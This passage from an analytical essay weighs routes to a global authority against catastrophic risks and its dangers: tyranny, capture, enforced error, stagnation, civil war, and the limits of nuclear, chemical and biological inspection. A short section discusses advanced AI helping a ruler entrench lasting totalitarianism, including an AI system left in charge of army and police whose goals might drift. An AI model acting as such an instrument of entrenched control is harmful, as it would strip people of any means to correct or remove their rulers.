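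The American states also had unusual advantages. They had recently fought a war together, most of their leaders shared a language and legal tradition, and they had British and Spanish territory on their borders. A world authority would have no foreign enemy to unite its members. Still, the American union broke down in 1861 over slavery, and more than 600,000 people died in the war that restored it. Koenig-Archibugi quotes the American realist Kenneth Waltz's warning that the prospect of world government would invite states "to prepare for world civil war".

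The European Union is more encouraging in one way, because its founding members had been enemies only a few years before it began. But it has not solved the problem Baruch faced. In 1952 six governments signed a treaty to create a common European army, and two years later the French parliament rejected it. The members still have their own armies, and throughout the Cold War they could rely on American protection. The world as a whole has no outside protector to reassure states while they disarm. EU members can also leave, as Britain did, which would be a serious weakness in an authority meant to bind unwilling states.

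### One body at a time

States might instead give power to single-purpose bodies, a little at a time, until together these amounted to a strong authority. The EU began this way. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) cites the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, which put the two main materials of war under common control. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister who proposed it, wanted to make war between France and Germany "not only unthinkable but materially impossible". Oppenheimer and his colleagues had wanted similar common control of uranium.

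Once such bodies exist, they tend to last. Jebari and Adler cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who argues that international institutions take a lot of effort to set up but little to maintain, so states usually find it easier to keep using them than to negotiate new ones. A body can also gain powers after a failure. The IAEA missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme until 1991. In 1997, its board approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access to many more places. More than 140 states have brought it into force.

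But the protocol is voluntary, so the states where it matters most can refuse it or stop applying it. Iran applied it for several years and stopped in 2021. International bodies can also lose powers they already have, as when the United States disabled the World Trade Organization's appeals stage by refusing to approve new judges. And nobody has found a way to get from specialised bodies to control over armies. Tännsjö once proposed that countries with safe borders disband their armies in return for guarantees and contribute forces to the United Nations, while a world parliament gradually gained power. He now calls this naive, though he thinks it might be feasible if the world had many centuries.

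Small steps could still be enough for some purposes. In the laboratory case, an agency could begin by inspecting members' laboratories, then add shared stocks of vaccines and later rules for companies that sell DNA, until staying outside became a serious disadvantage. The agency might never be able to force its way into a laboratory, but it might not need to if scientists in a state that refused to join needed imported equipment and wanted to publish abroad.

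### After a catastrophe

States created the two most ambitious international organisations after the two world wars. In 1919 the victors of the first war founded the League of Nations. Its council generally needed unanimity to act, and the United States never joined. In 1945 the victors of the second war founded the United Nations and gave the Security Council the power to bind every member. Australia and other smaller countries tried to limit the great powers' veto, but the great powers made clear that there would be no United Nations without it.

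States created a stronger body each time, but the strongest states, understandably, exempted themselves from it. A great war leaves the winners in charge of the negotiations and more reluctant to give up the weapons that saved them. A disaster without winners might have a better result, but Covid-19 was one, and governments declined to give the World Health Organization powers of command afterwards.

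The opportunity may also be short. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the early support for atomic control to fear of the bomb, the experience of the war, the rebuilding of international institutions and the prestige of the scientists who campaigned for it. Within a year of Hiroshima, the American government had largely stopped hoping for a deal. The consultants wrote their plan in about two months, and even that was almost too late. A plan worked out in detail before a disaster might therefore have a better chance than one begun afterward.

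Tännsjö adds that the kind of disaster matters. If the climate worsens gradually over fifty years, he expects rich countries to close their borders and look after themselves, which would make cooperation harder. If part of the West Antarctic ice sheet suddenly collapsed, nobody could mistake it for an ordinary conflict, and people might accept a global authority. For some dangers, though, any catastrophe bad enough to persuade governments would also leave them unable to act.

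### Imposition by a dominant power

A strong state could avoid the transition problem by conquering the others, since it would not need their agreement. Large states have often begun this way. In 221 BC the king of Qin finished conquering his six main rivals and became the first emperor of China. His dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later, but the idea of a united China survived.

No state has come close to controlling the whole world. Jebari and Adler think the British Empire came nearest, but it could not control other great powers far from Europe. The realist John Mearsheimer attributes such failures to the "stopping power of water", the extreme difficulty of sending armies across oceans to conquer a distant great power. Jebari and Adler reply that nuclear-powered fleets, satellites, long-range drones and cyberwarfare have made oceans less of an obstacle.

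That answers the point about oceans, but nuclear weapons are now a bigger obstacle to conquest. Long-range missiles let a great power strike distant countries, but also let those countries strike back. The United States had its best opportunity between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had the bomb. Even then it had very few bombs for most of the period, and it would have had to occupy the Soviet Union as well as defeat it. A country or company with a large enough lead in artificial intelligence might one day have a similar opportunity. Without such a lead, an attempt at conquest would probably cause the war that the authority was supposed to prevent. The French lawyer Pierre Dubois made much the same objection around 1306, predicting that any move towards a single ruler of the world would lead to endless wars and rebellions.

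### Tännsjö's temporary despot

Tännsjö has given up on his gradual plan and now proposes the reverse order, with world government first and democracy afterwards. He thinks too little time is left, because global warming may soon become unstoppable as its effects reinforce one another, and states will keep failing to agree until then. In a later abstract, he says that warming differs from other existential threats because it comes with a timeline, so people may be able to see that their last chance to act has come.

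He looks for an institution that could seize power and settles on the UN Security Council, because the World Economic Forum has neither money nor troops and the World Bank has only money. The idea came to him in 2018, when the Council's members met at the former home in Sweden of Dag Hammarskjöld, a past UN secretary-general, and he was struck that they were a group of ordinary people. In his proposal, the members would agree among themselves to take over, preferably with their governments' quiet support, and nobody would use the veto. The new government would deal only with global warming and would enforce its decisions with sanctions or military force. No country could secede, and national democracies could continue but would no longer be sovereign.

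It is unclear what the takeover would add. The Council could already declare global warming a threat to peace and require every country to act, if its members agreed. The only important difference would be that no member could later withdraw its agreement. Tännsjö says this is because the sovereign states would no longer exist. But he also says the new government would have no forces of its own at first and would have to rely on powerful member states. Those states would still have their armies, and a president who regretted the arrangement could recall the ambassador and return to the old policy.

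The others could then let the country go, which would make the world government another voluntary agreement, or use force to keep it in, which might mean a war between nuclear powers. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea also have nuclear weapons, but no permanent seat on the Council. They might accept a carbon tax from the five powers, but they would have good reason to resist an unelected government that claimed the right to use force against them and forbade them to leave.

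Tännsjö expects the despots to give way to democracy because they would need people's cooperation. Citizens will make large sacrifices only if they believe that others are doing their part and that the burdens are fair, and he thinks only a democratic procedure can convince them of this. He cites the political theorist Robert Goodin, who argues that once rulers become accountable to more people, the change is almost never reversed.

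This gives the despots only a fairly weak reason to share power. Governments have often obtained sacrifices through fear, propaganda or rewards for their supporters. The despots would also be well protected legally, because any change to the UN Charter requires the consent of all five permanent members. Tännsjö's own examples, Egypt and Tunisia, are also discouraging, because accountability declined in both countries within about ten years of the Arab Spring. To show that a revolution doesn't need a majority, he cites a survey in which 8 per cent of Egyptians and 16 per cent of Tunisians said they had joined the protests. But Egypt's army removed the elected president in 2013, and Tunisia's president suspended parliament in 2021. A world government might be even harder to remove if it developed its own means of staying in power.

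His argument works best as a challenge to people who reject despotism without offering another way to meet the deadline. If the only choices were extinction and a temporary dictatorship, many people would choose the dictatorship. But a council of ambassadors with no army does not seem to be a way to get one.

### Is a world state inevitable?

Alexander Wendt thinks a world state will come whether or not anyone plans it, probably within about 200 years. According to Jebari and Adler, his 2003 paper bases this prediction partly on the danger of modern weapons but mainly on people's desire for recognition. Individuals and nations want others to treat them as equals with rights of their own, and sometimes risk their lives for it. He argues that only mutual recognition is stable, because a weaker party that is denied recognition will keep resisting, and the stronger party gets little satisfaction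 from the respect of people it considers inferior.

Wendt thinks this pushes the world through several stages. States first recognise one another's right to exist, which makes wars more limited. Some still attack their neighbours, so the rest form a system of collective security. But members can opt out of that system, so everyone's recognition depends on the goodwill of the powerful. People will therefore keep struggling until a world state can guarantee recognition as a right. The process may go backwards at times, but Wendt thinks every arrangement short of a world state will eventually break down.

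People's desire for recognition is powerful, but so far it has created new states more often than it has merged existing ones. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, largely because colonised peoples wanted governments of their own. Wendt could reply that many of these states are now discovering how little sovereignty protects them from stronger ones. That may be true, but the weaker states could form alliances or acquire nuclear weapons instead of merging. His theory is also hard to test, because any setback can count as temporary.

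Koenig-Archibugi asks, more modestly, whether a democratic world state is achievable (some path leads to it from the present) and viable (it would have a reasonable chance of lasting and working as intended). To assess viability, he built statistical models of how long democracy survives in different countries, using 120 years of data on their geography, economies, cultures and societies. He then entered the characteristics of the whole world into the models, as if it were a single country, and estimated how long democracy would last there. To assess achievability, he used a similar simulation, along with opinion surveys and evidence about social movements, governments and the funding of international organisations.

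He concludes that a democratic world state is feasible enough to deserve serious discussion, but he declines to estimate how likely it is. His conclusion is a useful reply to people who dismiss the idea by repeating Kant's worries from the 1790s. However, the models have to extrapolate well beyond their data, because the simulated country would have nearly six times as many people as India and no real country has ever been without foreign neighbours. The models are also more informative about whether a world democracy could survive than about how to create one. People who tell a survey that they support a world government might still vote against any politician who offered to give it their country's nuclear weapons.

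Jebari and Adler draw on three schools of thought in international relations to argue that a "world system of governance" is likely. Some realists, who emphasise power and security, think nuclear weapons make it too dangerous for states to remain without a common authority. Constructivists, such as Wendt, emphasise ideas and identities. Liberals expect trade, institutions and democracy to strengthen one another until countries are so closely connected that war is practically impossible. Because the three schools start from different assumptions, their agreement might seem to be strong evidence.

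They do not predict the same thing, though. Jebari and Adler count both a centralised world state and a voluntary union like the EU as world systems of governance. A voluntary union might prevent wars among its members but have no power to close a laboratory in a country that refused to join. Jebari and Adler also select theorists who expect unity, which many realists don't. Mearsheimer argues that institutions reflect the interests of powerful states and cannot overcome the competition between them. Jebari and Adler note that liberals dispute this, but don't try to resolve the disagreement. The EU is good evidence for the liberals, but the history of the veto and the Baruch Plan fits Mearsheimer's view better, at least on matters of great powers' security.

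Jebari and Adler suggest that their system will probably take a few centuries to arrive, rather than a few millennia, if it arrives at all. They point to the growth of international institutions and to the rise of world trade from about 25 per cent of global GDP in 1972 to 63 per cent in 2022. But trade had already reached about 60 per cent by 2008, so nearly all of that rise came in the first 36 years.

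A few centuries could be too long to wait. Jebari and Adler cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has about a one in six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If the risk were the same next century, the chance of such a catastrophe within Wendt's 200 years would be about 31 per cent. Ord's figure is very uncertain, but even a much lower one would imply a substantial risk of catastrophe before the authority existed.

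## What could go wrong if one authority held this power?

Even if states created a global authority in time to prevent a catastrophe, the authority might cause one itself. It could become a tyranny that nobody could remove, or a faction could seize it for its own ends. Honest officials could make a mistake and enforce it everywhere at once. The world could also stagnate because no rival would be left to show that something else worked better. And people might go to war over who controlled the authority.

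Critics worry most about tyranny, partly because it might be permanent. Kant expected a universal monarchy to end in despotism. Tännsjö is willing to accept despotism for a while because he thinks separate states will not stop global warming in time. National despotisms have usually ended eventually, so an important question is whether a global one would too.

### Why past tyrannies ended

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) considers whether a totalitarian government could one day rule the whole world and keep its power. He begins with the twentieth-century totalitarian governments of Russia, Germany, China and other countries, which killed over 100 million civilians. Caplan thinks they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power. They used the rest to try to turn ordinary people, with their own selfish concerns, into willing servants.

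The main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's regime fell to foreign armies after less than thirteen years. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died in 1953, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives and began to introduce markets. In extracts on the economics blog Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky. If it was luck, future rulers could learn from their predecessors' mistakes.

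He thinks a regime's survival depends mainly on succession. The founders may be fanatics, but they die, and the next leaders may not believe in the cause as strongly. A regime could try to prevent this by raising its future leaders in isolation from anyone who lives differently. But a country with freer rivals would fall dangerously far behind them if it did this. It needs some of its most capable people to study foreign science and deal with foreigners, and those people are likely to be running the country in thirty years.

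With no rivals, a world government could isolate its future leaders without falling behind. No foreign army could overthrow it, and its subjects could not compare their lives with those of freer people abroad. Caplan therefore sees movement towards world government as the great political danger, and anything that helps a regime solve the problem of succession as the great technological one.

The Soviet Union fits this account well, since Mikhail Gorbachev began his reforms partly because the economy was falling behind the West's. North Korea fits it less well. The Kim family has ruled since 1948, next to a country that is now much freer and richer, and has handed power from father to son twice. Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland but does not seem to have become a reformer. His country has fallen far behind, as Caplan would predict, but the regime has survived.

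The terror that subsided after Stalin and Mao probably did so for internal reasons too, not only because of foreign influence. Stalin had killed many senior communists, so the survivors had an obvious interest in a system where they could lose an argument without being killed. Deng had himself been purged under Mao. A world dictator's lieutenants would have the same interest, even if there were no foreign countries. A world tyranny might therefore become milder after its founder died, though its people could still be far from free.

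Even so, losing foreign influence could greatly increase the time a country spends under tyranny. Suppose a free country has a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a tyranny, and a tyranny has a 2 per cent chance each year of becoming free. In the long run, the country would be a tyranny about a third of the time. If the chance of escape fell to 0.1 per cent because no outsiders were left to help, it would be a tyranny about 91 per cent of the time, even though its yearly chance of losing its freedom was still 1 per cent.

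### What surveillance and AI could change

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, has published an overview of "stable totalitarianism", a totalitarian regime that lasts for many millennia or forever. It argues that past regimes fell because of outside rivals, resistance at home and the problem of succession, and that advanced AI could help a ruler with all three. There would then be a realistic possibility of lock-in, where a situation becomes practically impossible to reverse.

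AI might give one state a decisive military lead. That state could then use surveillance to find anyone, at home or abroad, whose technology was beginning to catch up, and attack them before they became a threat.

Resistance at home has often succeeded because rulers depend on other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow and failed partly because troops would not attack the Russian parliament. A ruler with enough autonomous weapons would need far fewer soldiers, and one with good enough surveillance could find the leaders of a rebellion before they had any followers.

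Succession is the hardest of the three problems. A ruler might live much longer with better medicine, or screen possible successors for loyalty. 80,000 Hours adds that a ruler could leave an AI system in charge of the army and the police, with instructions to pursue the ruler's goals. Digital error correction could stop those goals from changing over the centuries.

But a ruler who relied on an AI system instead of an heir would need it to keep the goals its makers intended, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. New technology could also help people resist, for example by making it easier to share information. The main change may be that a tyranny would no longer have to fail eventually, because a future ruler might be able to avoid death and govern without the thousands of officials whose cooperation earlier rulers needed.

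A tyrant who took over a world government would not have to dominate other countries before entrenching his rule, as a tyrant who started with a single country would. However, 80,000 Hours suspects that the most likely route to lasting totalitarianism is through one of today's great powers. Defenders of a global authority can fairly reply that it might prevent any single state from gaining enough of a lead to dominate the others. Bostrom lists this among the advantages of a singleton, but also warns that surveillance and mind control could make a singleton permanently stable.

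### How likely is a lasting world tyranny?

In a later post on Econlib, Caplan quotes the chapter's estimate of a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He admits that the estimate involves guesswork, and says that anyone who fears for their own future because of his chapter is taking him too seriously. 80,000 Hours puts the risk of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century at below 1 per cent. It assumes that a dictator with the necessary technology who tried to entrench his rule would have about a 5 per cent chance of success.

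The two estimates are closer than they look. If the risk is the same in every century, 5 per cent over a thousand years is about 0.5 per cent per century. But this agreement is weak evidence, because 80,000 Hours knew of Caplan's figure and its own estimate also counts regimes that dominate only part of the world. Both numbers are guesses, since no such regime has ever existed.

Caplan's 5 per cent chance of lasting totalitarianism also covers futures in which nobody creates a world government, so the risk if somebody does create one could be considerably higher. For example, if there were an even chance of a world government within the thousand years, and all of the 5 per cent came from those futures, the chance that a world government would lead to lasting totalitarianism would be 10 per cent.

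The law professor Ilya Somin favours free trade and migration but opposes a world state in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (2017). In a later version for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he guesses that the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two of a world government's creation is "far less than 50 percent". He thinks even a small chance should make people hesitate, and that those who want a world government to prevent unlikely environmental disasters should be equally cautious about unlikely political ones.

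Somin also imagines a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship. The risk over a century would be 63 per cent, not the 37 per cent he gives, which is the chance that democracy would survive (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). With a yearly chance of 0.1 per cent, the risk would be about 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years. An institution meant to protect humanity indefinitely would therefore have to be far more stable than any democracy has existed long enough to show.

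### Would a world democracy stay free?

Defenders reply that a world government need not be a dictatorship. Bostrom points out that a singleton could contain many different people pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and that they or their elected representatives could decide what it does. The United States, Canada and Australia are federations that have remained free for more than a century.

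Somin answers that the central governments of all three have gained power over time, especially in crises, when constitutional limits tend to weaken. This is true, but the growth of their central governments has not made Canadians and Australians less free than their great-grandparents. The federations are better evidence that an authority's responsibilities will grow than that it will become a tyranny.

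In an earlier post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Somin concedes that no totalitarian movement has ever taken power in an advanced, long-established democracy, but he replies that most people in the world have never lived in one. He compares the world's average level of political development to that of Germany in 1933 or Russia in 1917. India is a partial counterexample. When India became a democracy, it was much poorer than Germany was in 1933, yet it has held competitive elections ever since, apart from 21 months of emergency rule in the 1970s. But some researchers who measure democracy no longer classify India as one, which weakens the example.

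One reader of Caplan's extracts on Econlib suggested that a would-be world dictator would lack a foreign enemy, which national dictators have found very useful for justifying emergency powers. This is a fair point, but rulers can also invent enemies at home. Stalin's police falsely accused great numbers of Soviet citizens of sabotage.

Defenders can also point out that dividing the world into separate states has not prevented totalitarianism. Every totalitarian government so far has been a national one, and North Korea's has nuclear weapons. But some critics of the vulnerable world hypothesis argue that powerful states are a main source of catastrophe, so it would be strange to entrust humanity's safety to the most powerful state of all. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people in four years before a Vietnamese invasion stopped them, but there would be no outside state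 to stop a world government that did the same.

The critics add that such an authority would have reasons to keep the most dangerous technologies for itself. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom suggests that the authority might hold nuclear weapons in case a state tried to break away, and that AI might analyse recordings of everyone's activities. Rulers who feared losing power would also be tempted to develop new weapons while forbidding everyone else to work on defences against them.

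The disagreement is partly about which outcome matters most. Imagine ten states with equal populations, each with an independent one in ten chance of being a tyranny. On average, a tenth of humanity would live under tyranny, and merging the states would not change that average if the new state had the same one in ten chance. But the merger would raise the chance that everyone lived under tyranny at once from one in ten billion to one in ten. Real states influence one another, so their chances are not independent, but at least one of several states is still more likely to be free than a single merged state. Someone who mainly wants fewer people to live under tyranny might not mind the merger, but someone who cares most about humanity's long-term future would strongly object, because a few free countries might be enough to preserve that future.

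### Capture by a faction

A faction can take over an authority without abolishing democracy or killing anyone. If an office already has the power to enter buildings, freeze money and order arrests in every country, a group that wants those powers only needs to win control of the office. 80,000 Hours worries that totalitarians could gain global control this way without force, much as they have taken over democracies from within.

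Less dramatic kinds of capture are more likely. In the laboratory case, large drug companies would have the most expertise and the most to lose from strict rules. They might supply many of the agency's inspectors and persuade it that their own experiments were safe and their smaller rivals' were not. The decision would hurt everyone else to some extent, but few people would lose enough to spend years fighting it. Industries capture national regulators too, but a company they treat unfairly can sometimes move its work abroad.

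Governments have already misused Interpol, a much weaker body that helps police forces find fugitives in other countries. Its constitution forbids it to get involved in political cases. In November 2018 Thailand arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a footballer who had fled from Bahrain and received asylum in Australia, because Bahrain had obtained an Interpol notice against him. Interpol withdrew the notice within days, but Thailand held him for more than two months. Bahrain did not control Interpol and could not make Thailand arrest anyone. A government that controlled a body with its own police could pursue its critics much more easily.

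An ideology can also capture an authority. Officials who join a body that prevents catastrophes are likely to worry about catastrophes, and they may sincerely see more and more activities as too dangerous to allow. Caplan is particularly frightened that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the justification for world government. He says people who want countries to unite against threats to humanity should consider that "unification itself is the greater threat".

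### One mistake, enforced everywhere

An authority could do great harm even if it stayed honest and democratic, because its mistakes would apply everywhere. When states decide separately, they rarely all make the same mistake. A West German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries prescribed it to pregnant women. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a government medical officer, refused to approve it without better evidence that it was safe, so relatively few American babies were affected.

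A world drug regulator might have made Kelsey's decision or West Germany's. If both were equally likely, a single regulator would not necessarily have done more harm on average, but the worst case would have been much worse. It might also have taken longer to discover the mistake, because doctors could not have compared countries that allowed the drug with countries that didn't.

Caplan thinks governments are especially likely to go wrong when they treat a problem as intolerable. He argues that countries that "did nothing" about poverty in the twentieth century often became rich through gradual growth, while those that waged total war on it often starved. This overstates the case for inaction, since many countries that grew rich also spent heavily on schools and public health. But China's famine after 1958 shows what can happen when a government forces a bad theory on hundreds of millions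 of people, and a world government with the same theory could have forced it on everyone.

Somin expects voters in a world democracy to do a poor job of correcting such mistakes. One vote almost never decides an election, so most people have little reason to study government policy. Many Americans already do not know which party controls their legislature. In a world election, each vote would count for even less, and voters would have to judge policies for continents they knew almost nothing about.

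For some dangers, however, varied decisions are a problem because of the unilateralist's curse: the more actors who can decide independently, the more likely it is that at least one will wrongly go ahead. A common decision makes a fatal approval less likely, but a mistaken ban does more harm when it applies everywhere. The case for a common decision is therefore strongest where a mistaken ban would do little harm.

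### Stagnation and the loss of exit

Bostrom describes several ways other states limit the damage when one state adopts a ruinous system. They may overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants. Their inventions eventually reach it, and their example can inspire its people to demand reform. None of this would work in a bad singleton, because "all the eggs are in one basket".

Rival states also give unusual ideas more than one chance. When Columbus proposed sailing west to Asia, the king of Portugal turned him down, and he later found support in Spain. The Portuguese experts were right that he had badly underestimated the distance, and a single European government might well have listened to them. The voyages were a catastrophe for the peoples of the Americas, so more experiments are not always better. But a world with one decision-maker would try fewer experiments and probably miss good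 ideas as well as terrible ones.

Somin similarly argues that competition between states for businesses and skilled workers discourages them from taxing too heavily and rewards those that find better economic policies. He cites nineteenth-century Britain and, more recently, the fast-growing economies of East Asia. A world government might suppress such competition, for example over tax. About 140 governments have endorsed a minimum tax of 15 per cent on multinational companies, and he thinks many will never put it into law unless somebody can make them. People who think tax competition mainly helps large companies avoid paying for public services would count this example in the authority's favour.

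An authority might also encourage stagnation deliberately. New industries make new groups powerful, as when European merchants and manufacturers began demanding political influence that aristocrats had held. A government whose main task was to stop dangerous inventions would have a ready excuse for banning any that threatened its own position.

Somin's most distinctive objection is that nobody could leave a world government, even if it became oppressive. Millions of people have escaped bad governments by moving to the United States, Canada or Australia. He also thinks people often choose better when they decide where to live than when they vote, because the choice makes a real difference to their lives and gives them a reason to inform themselves.

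Yet many people already have nowhere to go. About 300 million people, less than 4 per cent of the world's population, live outside the country where they were born, and richer countries turn away many others who want to come. Somin accepts that a world government might open these borders, giving people more choice between regions, but he doubts that it would, because many governments restrict movement even inside their own countries. Free movement between regions would also not protect people from laws that the world government applied everywhere.

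Defenders can answer some of this by limiting the authority to a few issues. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies within itself, and warns against assuming that every singleton would be as rigid and unimaginative as a large human bureaucracy. Wendt's world state could similarly leave the economy and culture to its members. Regions could then copy one another's successes, at least where the authority allowed them to differ.

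### War over the authority

A world government is supposed to end wars between states, but people could fight wars over who controls it. Between 235 and 284 the Roman Empire had more than twenty emperors, most of whom died violently, as one army after another tried to put its own commander on the throne. The Taiping rebellion in China, which lasted from 1850 to 1864, killed perhaps 20 million people. Waltz meant this kind of conflict when he warned of world civil war.

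A global authority would leave people no other country to move to, which could make such a war more likely. Suppose a faction would lose 10 units if its rivals took over the authority, and that by fighting a war it would lose 4 units and have an even chance of stopping them. It would lose 9 on average if it fought and 10 if it didn't, so it has a reason to fight. If its members could instead move to a country their rivals didn't control, and lose only 3 by moving, they would do better to leave at once, because they would lose 5.5 on average if they fought first and left only if defeated.

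Fear could start a war even if no faction wanted to rule the others. Each might think its rivals were about to seize the authority's weapons, and try to seize them first. Regular elections and trusted courts would reduce this fear, because the losers could expect another chance at power. The danger would be greatest while the authority was new and nobody knew whether it would keep its promises.

### Narrow and general powers

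An agency that deals only with dangerous laboratories would not pose all these dangers to the same degree as a world government.

| Danger | Laboratory agency | World government |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting tyranny | Unlikely unless it gains general surveillance or an army | Possible, because it would control armies, courts and police |
| Capture | A company, state or movement could bend its rules | A faction could use the whole state against its opponents |
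| Enforced error | Could block important medicines or approve a fatal experiment | Could affect any area of life |
| Stagnation | Mainly in one field of research | Could reach the economy, politics and culture |
| War over control | Unlikely, since there is little to win | Possible, since control could decide everyone's future |

Any global authority could be captured or could enforce an error, because these risks arise whenever its decisions bind everyone. The risks of tyranny and of war over control depend more on how much force the authority has. Einstein's proposed world government had a narrow task, but anyone who captured its weapons might have been able to take the other powers of a state too.

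An authority could also expand gradually. Somin thinks that strong global institutions may turn into a world state in all but name, and that voters would be slower to resist one that did not call itself a government. This expansion is not inevitable, since the World Trade Organization's recent history shows that international bodies can also lose power. But even a narrow mandate may require broad powers. Inspectors can check a few hundred large laboratories without watching anyone else, but to find one person making a disease at home, they might have to watch nearly everyone. Whoever controlled the agency could use the same surveillance to find political opponents.

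## Could the authority stop defectors and still be kept in check?

An authority strong enough to close a laboratory in any country might also be strong enough to ignore the courts and parliaments meant to control it. Federations face a version of this problem. *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (De Figueiredo and Weingast, 1997) describes two dilemmas that every federation has to solve: how to stop the central government from overwhelming its members, and how to stop the members from free riding. Solving one can make the other worse. Kant feared that a universal monarchy would be too weak as well as too strong. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he predicts that its laws will lose their force as its range extends, and that its "soulless despotism" will finally collapse into anarchy.

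Suppose each of ten states has one unit of military strength and the authority has three and a half. The authority could defeat any three of them, but any four could defeat it, so it could punish a few defectors without being able to rule everyone. Real states are much less equal. The United States accounts for more than a third of the world's military spending, so an authority that could overpower it would also be stronger than most coalitions that didn't include the United States. Nuclear weapons make comparisons of military strength less meaningful, because a state with a few dozen warheads that could survive an attack can do terrible harm to a much stronger opponent. Such states might have to disarm before the authority could coerce them, and they would then be less able to resist it.

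The authority would need less force if it could act before a defector had a weapon. Whether it could act that early depends on what its inspectors can see.

### Uranium, nerve gas and germs

Nuclear weapons are relatively easy to police because the materials for them are hard to make. Governments that accept safeguards tell the IAEA how much nuclear material they have and where they keep it. Inspectors check these reports by weighing and sampling the material, sealing containers, installing cameras, and wiping surfaces for dust that might reveal undeclared work.

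Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can't account for every gram of nuclear material, so they aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount someone might be able to make a bomb from. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, this is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Critics think the threshold is too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces an estimate that a technically advanced state could make a 20-kiloton bomb, about as powerful as the one that destroyed Nagasaki, with only 3 kilograms of plutonium. Detection could also come too late. The IAEA aims to notice within about a month if material ready for use in a bomb goes missing, but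 it estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days.

Large plants are especially difficult. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the error could be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. In 2003 Japanese officials reported that their Tokai plant's accounts were 206 kilograms short after a quarter of a century of operation. They blamed waste and faulty calculations, and nobody found evidence of theft. The same center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* criticizes the IAEA for being reluctant to treat such discrepancies as violations, and says that some have remained unresolved for years or even decades.

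Inspectors also have to look for material that a government never declared. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA and an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of these states. For another 61, it could conclude this only for the material they had declared.

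The United States and the Soviet Union got around some of these difficulties by writing arms treaties that mainly limited missiles and aircraft, not warheads (Deudney 2024, *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*). A missile silo or a bomber is much easier to photograph from space than a warhead in a bunker.

Chemical weapons are harder to police, because ordinary factories use many of the same ingredients. Members of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention declare their weapons and relevant factories to an organisation in The Hague, which has supervised the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The organisation carries out the inspection unless three-quarters of its executive council vote within twelve hours to stop it, so the accused state has no veto.

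No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection. A member that wrongly accused another would be embarrassed, and might have to open its own sites in return. Syria showed the limits of inspecting only what a government declares. In 2013 it joined the convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its air force used the nerve agent sarin again in 2017.

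The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the leak only in 1992. Members spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would not catch cheats and might expose commercial and military secrets.

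The Americans had their own secrets to protect, but their doubts about catching cheats were reasonable. A laboratory can use the same equipment for vaccines and weapons, and it can destroy a dangerous culture before inspectors arrive and regrow it later. Regular visits would still make a large programme like the Soviet one much harder to hide, but they would do little about one person working at home. An authority over germs might therefore need mass surveillance, while one over uranium, or over AI chips from a handful of factories, could work without it.

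### A camera around every neck

Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon shows what that might involve. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck that would send sound and video to computers. AI software would look for suspicious objects and hand movements and alert a human "freedom officer", who could question the wearer through the tag or send the police. People could take off their tags only in places with enough other sensors. Software would blur intimate parts of the body, and machines and people would monitor the officers for abuse.

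Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person per year, watching the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For eight billion people, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year, well under half of what governments spend on their armed forces. He thinks the system might save money by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

False alarms would probably be manageable. If the software wrongly flagged each person once every thousand days, officers would have eight million false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, about 170,000 officers on eight-hour shifts could deal with them. Missed attacks are a bigger problem. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass destruction, and the system stopped 99 per cent of them, about 80 would still get through, which would be far too many if they could release a deadly enough disease.

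The authority could build the system in advance and leave it switched off. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", because a future ruler would only need to switch it on. He suggests requiring permission from all of several independent parties before the system can operate, and showing officials only the information they need. Cryptography could enforce part of this. But a faction that gained control of all the parties could give itself permission, and even if they stayed independent, any one of them could refuse during a real attack.

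He also argues that building such a system carefully in calm times might make totalitarianism less likely, if frightened governments would otherwise build a worse one during a crisis. This is possible, but the earlier system could also become the starting point for the worse one.

### Limits on the authority

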